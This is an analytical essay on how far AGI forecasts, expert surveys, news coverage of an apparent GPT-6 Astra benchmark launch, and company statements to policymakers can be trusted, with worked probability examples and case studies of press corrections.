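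AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how much a track record depends on which forecasts are selected. The site tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by August 2026 it had judged five of its twelve. Only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal was correct. The other four were wrong: Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

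One hit in five is weak evidence of poor forecasting because five questions are very few. If each loud prediction independently had an even chance of coming true, 19% of such samples (6/32) would still contain one hit or none. Loud predictions are also likely to be extreme. And the site marks a forecast as missed at its deadline, whether the event comes a few months later or never. That helps reconcile the two reviews, because company leaders can be roughly right about the direction of AI progress while regularly getting the timing wrong.

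### What the surveys asked

The 76% figure that the AI Now Institute cites comes from a survey of 475 AI researchers published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Salvaggio (2025) reports it under the headline *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. But AAAI asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, without specifying a date. A researcher who thought AGI needed one new idea, and expected that idea within a year, would have been among the 76%. Some respondents may also have taken "current AI approaches" to mean only training larger models on more text, while others may have included reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

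The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked when AGI would arrive. The survey counted a system as AGI if it was on the market and outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

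Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050, though this is only approximate because the figures are medians. Without the assumption, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

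The panel's definition of AGI leads to a later date because AI must outperform the best people in every occupation. If AI outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but not the best negotiators, it would not count as AGI under this definition, though many people would have been calling it AGI for years.

Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts, however. The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results more than the choice of milestone. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting a harder milestone than the panel was, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, apparently including physical work. Half of them still expected it by 2030, about twenty years before the panel's median date for the easier milestone.

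Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. For its AGI question, the institute asked whether more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so respondents were predicting their colleagues' verdict as well as the technology. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a similar framing caused a mistake in the panel's first report, which the institute revised after a blogger called titotal explained it. For example, if a forecaster expects 30% of a panel to describe progress in 2030 as "rapid" whatever happens, an answer of 30% doesn't mean the forecaster sees a 30% chance of rapid progress.

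Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the public in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults (PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study). On average, staff expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 75% of their own working hours by 2030, while US workers said 28%. Anthropic's economists also entered the answers into a model of the economy. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% based on the public's answers, about twice the usual rate, and 17.1% based on the staff's.

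### Hassabis, Legg and Chollet

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed the severe test of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Judging by the name, this is a lower bar than Hassabis's, so the two forecasts differ by more than their dates. Legg's has the advantage that it can be scored at the start of 2028, if he and his critics agree on what would count. Its Brier score will be 0.12 if Minimal AGI has arrived by then and 0.42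 if it has not.

François Chollet's change of view is more informative than either date, because he had long been sceptical of language models. He once said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field's attention to them. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he brought forward his AGI date after GPT-6 Astra far outscored earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark he designed, and that he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. He had built the test to expose a weakness and changed his forecast when the weakness shrank, as a good forecaster should. A month later TechRadar published the old remark as its quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*), which shows why anyone quoting an expert on AI should check when the remark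 was made.

### "Most researchers doubt that AGI is near, so policymakers should too"

Salvaggio uses the AAAI survey to argue that governments should stop organising AI policy around AGI. A legislator who cannot judge the technical arguments has good reason to follow the majority of specialists, as legislators do on vaccines or bridge safety.

Specialists in AI have not been good at forecasting its progress, and knowing how a model works evidently doesn't enable them to predict how good the next one will be. Engineers who approve a bridge have seen many similar bridges stand or fall, but AI researchers asked about 2054 had no comparable experience to draw on. They expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a major open problem in mathematics, and it took less than two.

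A defender of the consensus can answer that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check each proof and a developer can train a model on the results. The cautious majority has been right so far on slower, messier matters such as employment, which is closer to the panel's definition of AGI than theorems are. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive across the whole economy by 2028. The possibility still deserves attention, because even the panel's experts, who are the sceptics in this comparison, gave figures that imply about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039.

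*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) supports a narrower claim that holds up better. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, so a policymaker can reasonably conclude that the leaders' views are not typical of experts. Some of Salvaggio's advice is also sound regardless of when AGI arrives. He warns governments against postponing decisions about climate change in the hope that AGI will solve it, which would be unwise even if AGI were likely by 2030.

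### "Insiders see more, so believe them"

Employees of AI companies use models before the public does and know whether the latest training methods are working. In Todd's review, the companies' leaders also had a better forecasting record than the superforecasters. Anyone who dismissed everything the companies said in early 2025 as marketing would have been badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and about revenue.

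Anthropic's survey suggests that inside knowledge explains less of the difference between staff and public forecasts than one might think. PyTorchKR notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today but differed about the future. If staff were relying on secret knowledge of much stronger models, one would expect them to rate current AI more highly too.

Insiders could reply that they know how fast AI has been improving because they have watched several generations of models arrive. They also use AI more intensively. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

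But that experience comes mostly from an AI company, where many people write software. Over half the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers say the same about theirs. Both groups could be right, because each was describing its own job. A programmer at Anthropic probably knows more than a nurse about what the next model will do, but less about what nursing involves. Insiders' forecasts therefore deserve considerable weight on what models will do in software and research over the next year or two, but less on when AI will transform hospitals or schools.

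Todd's rule that "six months" from a company leader means six to 18 months can be used as a crude correction. It would widen Hassabis's two to three years to two to nine years. Todd based the rule on short-range promises, so it may not hold for longer ones, but the corrected range is probably a better basis for planning than the original.

### What to do with a range of forecasts

Policymakers can often make a decision without knowing whose forecast is right. Suppose a labour ministry could spend $1 billion on a system for supporting workers after mass redundancies, and the system would save $20 billion if AGI arrived by 2039. Ignoring interest, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. The cautious panel's forecast implies a chance of about 20%, and company leaders' forecasts imply a much higher one, so the ministry can go ahead whichever is right.

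Other decisions help only if a forecast is right and do harm if it is wrong. A health service that stopped training radiologists because of Hinton's prediction would have been short of them in 2021 and needed years to train more. A 20% or even a 60% chance that the forecast is right is not enough to justify a decision like that.

It also helps to ask advisers for a range of dates. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A headline date such as 2050 leaves out both. An adviser who gives the years by which AGI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely reveals much more about their uncertainty, and can't later claim to have been right whatever happened.

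Near-term results can show when a long-range forecast needs revision. The same panel's median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doesn't refute the date of 2050, but a ministry relying on that date should ask the panel again, especially as the survey came before the autumn's mathematical results. The panel's views were already changing between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when the share of returning experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

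The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses a milestone that an official could understand without knowing any benchmarks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had moved its forecast dates slightly earlier, though it said they had not changed much.

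Governments can now also get forecasts from AI cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs did much worse, so a government would still need to choose programs by their track records. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers have yet to establish whether AI can handle conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Legislators need answers to these questions most, because they usually ask when AGI will arrive in order to decide whether a particular law would help.

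## How well do journalists check AI claims?

Few legislators read benchmark tables or forecasting surveys. They usually learn about an AI claim from a news story, after several people have shortened the claim. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it listed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside a 7.8% from a different harness. The company's own notes disclosed the difference, so a reporter could notice it without technical training.

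### How the 99.9% travelled

OpenAI's post was the first to separate the score from its test conditions. OpenAI wrote in the opening paragraph that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but mentioned the harness only in a footnote. ARC Prize gave both of Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in one sentence at the top of its report.

Some reporters saw a draft of OpenAI's post before it was published. The company held a closed briefing and sent out material under embargo, which meant reporters could read it early but agreed not to publish before 2 pm New York time. The draft put Astra's score at 98.6%, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Both that score and the published one appear in ARC Prize's results, so OpenAI seems to have replaced the score at maximum effort with the best of the six scores.

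An embargo gives reporters time to read, but it makes outside comment hard to get, since most outsiders haven't seen the material. By their timestamps, Franzen's story for VentureBeat appeared 12 seconds after 2 pm and Axios' story seven seconds later. ARC Prize posted its two scores at 3:39 pm New York time, according to the copy of its post in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the first stories could not quote it. Even without it, Franzen saw from OpenAI's evaluation notes that the other models might have run under different configurations, and he warned readers on launch day that the comparison "isn't straightforward".

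Headlines also omitted caveats. Axios and VentureBeat both led with Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' text added that Brockman left the verdict to users and that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do in real work, but it quoted only OpenAI staff. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) turned Brockman's "I think we're there" into a plain announcement, although it was properly sceptical about his other claim, that the US government had reviewed the model. Horne (2026), also writing at second hand, kept the hedge in very few words, telling readers at the top of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, though its president personally thought it was.

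Descriptions of the test became vaguer as the story moved between languages. A Chinese report by 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, called ARC-AGI-3 an "AGI test" in its headline and said Astra had scored almost full marks. It came out about two and a half hours after OpenAI's public announcement and shows signs of haste, such as converting Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens into 6.7 billion yuan instead of about 67 yuan. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) reported that Astra had risen from 0.51% half a year earlier to well above a human average of 48%. Astra had not been released half a year earlier, so the 0.51% must belong to another model. The 48% is OpenAI's own estimate for the public games, while the 99.9% comes from the semi-private ones, so readers had no way of telling that the three numbers came from three different set-ups.

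American politicians were mostly away that week, with the Senate in recess until 14 September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). But a month later, Scott Bessent put the power of Chinese models at "80%, 90%" without naming the test behind the figure, a fair example of how test results appear in political speeches.

### How the press corrected itself

Forlini used a public web archive to compare copies of OpenAI's post, and published her comparison the day after the launch. She also asked why the post had temporarily disappeared. OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it.

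The Next Web went further and checked its own coverage. After explaining the difference in harness, it told readers that the mismatched comparison "ran widely, and it ran here", and that a follow-up story had relied on the same comparison to describe Astra as matching people. Outlets seldom do this, and it probably gained The Next Web more trust than it lost. But readers who see only the old article will miss the admission, so the original needs a note too.

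The Next Web also reported two explanations for the changing scores. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves. They found that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes were more innocent, because settings and grading often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would help under either explanation.

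### Coverage that asked outsiders

Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, took four days over its story, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). It put the claim by Brockman, OpenAI's president, to Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, and Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney. Walsh explained that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. Johnson examined OpenAI's two definitions of AGI. The vaguer one describes systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant and smarter at what. The article also added useful context by reporting that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

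A reader of this story would have a much better idea of what the score could support. "Experts disagree" was true of the two specialists the magazine quoted, who both rejected the claim. But the article didn't bring out that experts also disagree with each other. Scholars who think current models already qualify as AGI are easy to find, such as the four in San Diego who wrote in *Nature*.

Other reporters relied more on independent test results than on opinions. On 4 September the French trade publication LeMagIT based its coverage on results from the testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which had found no major overall advance but fewer hallucinations and better programming. By late October EconoTimes had put both of Astra's scores in a headline. It added that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, which is much closer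 to the company's definition of AGI than any puzzle game. Reporters could have asked about the missing result at the briefing.

### What studies of coverage have found

The best-known study of British AI coverage is now old. Researchers at the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism in Oxford, examined eight months of reporting in six UK news outlets in 2018, a sample of 760 articles according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* adds that a third of the articles were based on industry sources, mostly senior executives. That was nearly twice the share for academics and six times the share for government.

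Even this finding has been reported inconsistently. The 2018 release gives the figure as 33% of articles, while a later Reuters Institute essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as 33% of unique sources. These are different quantities, since a single article can quote several people.

Newer studies find that the press is more cautious, at least in the United States. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that they mostly wrote about everyday uses and present effects rather than speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This is consistent with the concern about one-sided sourcing, but the sourcing may not be the cause, because product stories are usually positive anyway and also tend to quote vendors.

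*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the largest comparison. It covers 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were about AI, and the other 4,000 served as a comparison group. Two language models identified each article's tone and its moral, in the sense that a fable has a moral. Human readers checked a sample of the morals' keywords and judged 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's to be at least moderately relevant.

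In North America, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But 40.8% of the comparison articles from the same North American outlets were negative, so American and Canadian papers were less negative about AI than about other news. They also drew cautionary morals more often than papers elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points, and two thirds of that gap disappeared once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. A cautionary moral and a negative tone are nearly the same thing, so this adjustment may remove some of the difference it is meant to explain. The study still gives policymakers a good reason not to assume that newspapers in other countries cover AI as their own do.

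None of these studies measured accuracy. They coded articles for topics, sources, tone and morals, but a cautious article can contain a mismatched benchmark comparison as easily as an excited one. To find out how often AI stories are wrong, specialists would have to check each claim against the evidence for it, which is slow.

Petroc Sumner and colleagues did this for health news in their 2014 study of British university press releases. The pattern described above for causal claims also held for two other kinds of exaggeration. When a release overstated the advice that followed from a paper, 58% of news stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. For conclusions about humans drawn from animal research, the figures were 86% and 10%. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, but the simplest explanation is that reporters copied what they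 received. Sumner and colleagues also found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage. If the same is true of AI, a company that printed the matched pair of scores would lose very little attention.

Scholars also lose caveats. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, says a study of 30 years of *The New York Times* found that coverage moved from largely optimistic to more critical. The study, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, found that coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although particular worries such as loss of control had grown.

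### Eighteen pitfalls

In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 articles about AI from major publications and listed 18 recurring faults. Four concern comparisons with people. Reporters write as if a tool acted on its own, illustrate it with humanoid robots, and liken it to human intelligence or human skill without saying how either was measured. Six are kinds of overstatement, including hyperbole, loose analogies with electricity or the Industrial Revolution, unsupported predictions, and misreporting what a study found. In two, reporters treat company staff as neutral sources and repeat their publicity phrases. The remaining six concern limitations. Reporters leave them out, bury them, or attribute them to "skeptics" as if they were a matter of temperament. They also overlook the human labour behind a system, give performance figures without any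 uncertainty, and suggest that nobody could understand how the system works.

Much of the Astra coverage fits the list. The two headlines published in the minute of the launch repeated a publicity phrase, and the stories that reported the performance figure of 99.9% against 7.8% left out its caveat.

Some items on the list are less useful now than they were in 2022. Comparisons between AI systems and people were usually imprecise then, and reporters were right to distrust them. But ARC Prize had measured how people played the same games before it compared Astra with them, so an editor who cut that as a "flawed human comparison" would be removing good evidence. The item on predictions is also less useful, since many predictions that sounded unsupported in 2022 turned out to be too low. The list works better as a set of questions about evidence than as a list of banned phrases.

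### Why the checking is thin

Reporters depend on companies for access, which makes scrutiny awkward. OpenAI chooses whom it briefs, and Marcus, a critic of the company, complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at Astra while sceptics did not. Reporters who embarrass a company may worry that it won't invite them to the next briefing. Scrutiny is still possible, since Franzen had the same briefing and deadline as everyone else and printed the caveat.

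Speed probably matters more. A story published at 2 pm gets readers that a better story at 6 pm will not, and an outlet without a place at the briefing has to write from other outlets' reports. Few newsrooms employ anyone who routinely reads evaluation tables, and the reporter covering a launch may well be covering a phone or a lawsuit the next day. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, gave media reporting on AI "around two out of 10" in remarks that the Reuters Institute quotes, though this is one person's opinion and may be harsh. The checks that worked in September were reading footnotes and comparing web pages, which an editor could teach in an afternoon.

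Many publishers also have a financial conflict of interest when they cover AI, because since 2023 they have sold AI companies the right to use their articles. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for Axios newsrooms in four American cities. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement while licensing its work to Amazon. There is little direct evidence that these contracts change coverage, and both Axios and the *Journal* have published stories that AI companies disliked. Reporters often have no part in the contracts and may not know their terms. Still, a publisher that would disclose owning shares in a company should also disclose a contract of this size beside the story.

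Philanthropic donors pay for some of the reporting that newsrooms can't afford. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds reporters to cover AI at established outlets and publishes Transformer, the newsletter Irwin writes for. Its donors have included the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also spends heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, object that this funding pushes coverage towards the donors' fears. Defenders answer that the host newsroom edits the work and that donors have no say over it.

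That answer deals with interference in a particular story, but not with selection. A programme can shape coverage by choosing which reporters to support and which subject they cover. The same foundation has also funded Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, which AI reporters often quote. When a reporter and a research group they quote have the same donor, they are less independent of each other than they look. Readers ought to know about the shared funding even if the facts are sound, as most of those two groups' figures seem to be. AI companies also fund journalism. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft offered up to $10 million in cash and credits to a programme that helps American local newspapers use AI.

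### Errors that run against AI

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI by one of the most experienced reporters on the subject, overstated a planned data centre's water use relative to that of local residents. Hao wrote that the data centre, which Google planned in the Cerrillos district of Santiago, Chile, would use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. The blogger Andy Masley pointed out that this could not be right. The figure for the residents was in the wrong unit because litres had been confused with cubic metres, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Hao acknowledged the mistake and issued a correction.

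Simple arithmetic would have exposed the unit error. Google's permit allowed 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, each resident would use 61 litres a year, or about a sixth of a litre a day, for drinking, cooking and washing. With the right unit, the permitted maximum is roughly what the residents use. That is still a serious demand on a dry region, and Hao could have made her point with the correct figure.

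An author, her publisher and many reviewers missed the error, quite possibly because it suited what they already believed. Readers who would have attacked an inflated benchmark score had little reason to check the arithmetic. Newsrooms that usually take a cautious tone should probably expect more mistakes like this one than like the Astra one, and it is a good habit for journalists to be most careful in checking the numbers they would most like to print.

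### Finding an expert by the deadline

Science media centres quickly put reporters in touch with specialists. The first opened in London in 2002, after damaging coverage of vaccines and genetically modified crops, and other countries later opened their own. They collect scientists' comments on breaking news and hold briefings that any registered journalist can attend. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), published on 22 September, reports on a briefing held the previous Friday, about two weeks after the Astra launch. Three senior Spanish researchers took questions on whether the warnings of catastrophe then in the news were science or marketing.

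Ramón López de Mántaras thought that describing models in human terms helped companies exaggerate their abilities to investors. Senén Barro saw no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent, but worried about cybersecurity and weak regulation. Nuria Oliver was more concerned that today's systems can behave dangerously in ways nobody foresaw. Together they gave reporters a wider range of views than a single quotation would have. The arrangement's weakness is that one office picks the speakers for many newspapers. Nobody quoted in the published account considers the extinction warnings well founded, although many leading AI researchers do. A centre could address this by inviting one of them or by telling reporters how opinion in the field divides.

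In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed how a layperson, such as a reporter with no training in the subject, can choose between two experts. He lists five things the layperson can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their qualifications, their interests, and their past record. He warns that agreement counts only to the extent that the experts reached their views independently. If ten professors all base their views on the same company post, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the post itself.

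A machine-learning researcher can judge a harness but has no special knowledge of whether a model could replace nurses, so journalists need to consider which qualifications are relevant to an AI claim. Industry ties matter too, which is why the Reuters Institute followed up its 2018 study with *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which tracked news mentions of the 150 most cited academics. A professor who also draws a salary from an AI company is a useful source, but journalists should mention both roles. Comments that go against the speaker's known leanings are especially informative. Marcus has spent years attacking OpenAI's claims, so his calling Astra "pretty impressive" within hours of its launch is more informative than the same words from an investor.

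Reporters who fear seeming partisan often give each side equal space, which can also mislead readers. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about 53% of articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers had given roughly equal weight to human and natural causes, long after most climate scientists had settled on human causes. Whether AI coverage risks the same mistake depends on the question. Whether two test harnesses differ is a question of fact, and reporters don't need to quote a doubter about that or about a proof that Lean has accepted. Experts do disagree about when AGI will arrive, and no majority is large enough to make a dissenter unrepresentative. But one enthusiast and one sceptic are still a poor sample, since most forecasters fall somewhere between them. Reporters could instead give a survey's range of dates and the definition of AGI it used, which takes no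 more room than two quotations.

Asking both experts the same narrow question often helps. Brockman and Walsh would presumably agree on what Astra scored and under which settings, and would disagree only about what "AGI" means. Walsh also made a prediction that reporters could check. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't. A news outlet could test that by giving an eight-year-old and Astra the same simple tasks.

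Some remedies cost almost nothing. Since 2018 the London centre has promoted a label for the top of health press releases. It states whether the work is peer-reviewed, what type of study it is, and whether the subjects were people, animals or cells. An AI company could similarly label each headline score with the harness, the effort setting and the name of the tester. Until companies do, reporters can ask for those three facts at the briefing and print them next to the score.

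## What happens when policymakers rely on company statements?

Senior politicians can hear AI companies' views directly by inviting a chief executive to lunch or appointing an industrialist as an adviser, and their staff can look up what executives have said in public. Politicians can then repeat a company's view in a speech or write it into law before any outside scientist has examined it. One well-documented example began with a remark about AI in a speech on the European Union's budget.

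### The budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budget. On 20 May 2025 she told a conference that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, according to the published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025).

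She was arguing that the EU, which commits 90% of its budget in advance, should keep more money free for unforeseeable events such as floods. The AI remark was an illustration, and her proposal doesn't depend on it. If nobody can predict where technology is going, a reserve is useful whether AI matches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what evidence lay behind the remark. The Commission replied about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest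 honour.

On 10 November 2025, a group of 73 scientists from Europe and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their letter, quoted at length in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The letter left Bengio out of its account of the Commission's sources, which made the sourcing look somewhat worse than it was. Within a week, more than 200 people had signed.

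A Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said the Commission meant only that AI was advancing faster than people had once expected, and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had already given the speech this charitable reading, in *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*. The spokesperson's position is sensible, but weaker than von der Leyen's original statement, which gave a date.

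### Judging the remark in 2025 and again in 2026

Von der Leyen's remark was hype, given the evidence available in May 2025. She did not define "human reasoning" and expressed no doubt about the date. The best public models at the time still failed most of the FrontierMath problems. Even Amodei had been more careful, writing in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

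Better evidence was easy to find. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Von der Leyen could have strengthened her case for a flexible budget by citing this survey to show that expectations were changing fast.

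AI's results in 2026 gave her remark much more support. AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the human baseline. In mathematics, "approach human reasoning" understated the progress. The remark is harder to judge if reasoning includes the everyday judgement of a nurse or a negotiator. *Apply AI Strategy Submission of Evidence* (2025), which the Dutch organisation ALLAI sent to the Commission, cited an assessment that put AI between levels 2 and 3 of 5 on abilities such as social interaction, creativity and critical thinking. Nobody has shown that AI now matches people on all of these.

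The scientists had called the statement "unscientific" and "inaccurate". The first criticism still stands, because it concerns how the Commission reached its view. The second has held up poorly. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad four months before the letter. That result didn't prove von der Leyen right, but it was empirical evidence for such predictions. A reader who trusted the letter would have learned where the Commission got its information but would have been badly prepared for AI in 2026.

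A company's statement about its own model is weak evidence if the company would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can do some task. The company will certainly announce that it can if this is true, and will announce it 90% of the time even if it is false. The announcement should then raise the official's estimate only to 32% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9)). Now suppose an independent tester would report success 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A favourable report from that tester should raise the estimate from 30% to 66%. An official who relies on the company may still be right, but only about as often as someone who never heard the announcement.

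### Lobbyists, witnesses and briefings

Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure because the EU and the United States both keep public registers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated in October 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years before. In the United States, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The European figure covers every digital issue, not just AI, and companies declare their own spending. Neither figure measures how much the lobbying influenced policy. Some of what lobbyists tell officials is also true and useful.

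Committee chairs decide which experts lawmakers hear in public. On 8 May 2025, the US Senate's commerce committee held a hearing on winning the AI race. The four witnesses were the heads of OpenAI, the chip maker AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave, and the president of Microsoft. All four companies gain when governments expect a great deal from AI. Two years earlier, a Senate judiciary subcommittee had heard Altman alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, so a senator who doubted Altman's answer could immediately ask one of his critics about it. Two hearings are too few to establish what is typical. That would require counting witnesses over several years, with a separate count of witnesses whose research is funded by companies.

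Company leaders also meet policymakers in more private settings. Euronews (2026) reported that Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies were due to join G7 leaders for a working lunch in June 2026. At the time, the Commission was working out how Anthropic's decision to halt access to two of its models would affect European users. The leaders had good reason to question Amodei in person, but a lunch leaves no public transcript, so outsiders can't check the answers.

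Officials also depend on companies to explain the technology. By early May 2026, Anthropic had briefed European Commission representatives on the cyber capabilities and risks of its Mythos model, which could find critical software vulnerabilities, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. The developer of a new model often knows far more about it than anyone else, so officials should accept such briefings. But they may learn only the results of the tests the company chose to run, and not know which others to ask for.

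Technically trained staff can make policymakers less dependent on company statements. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in a safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which would help in questioning Anthropic about Mythos. Some members of the US Congress borrow technical fellows for the same purpose.

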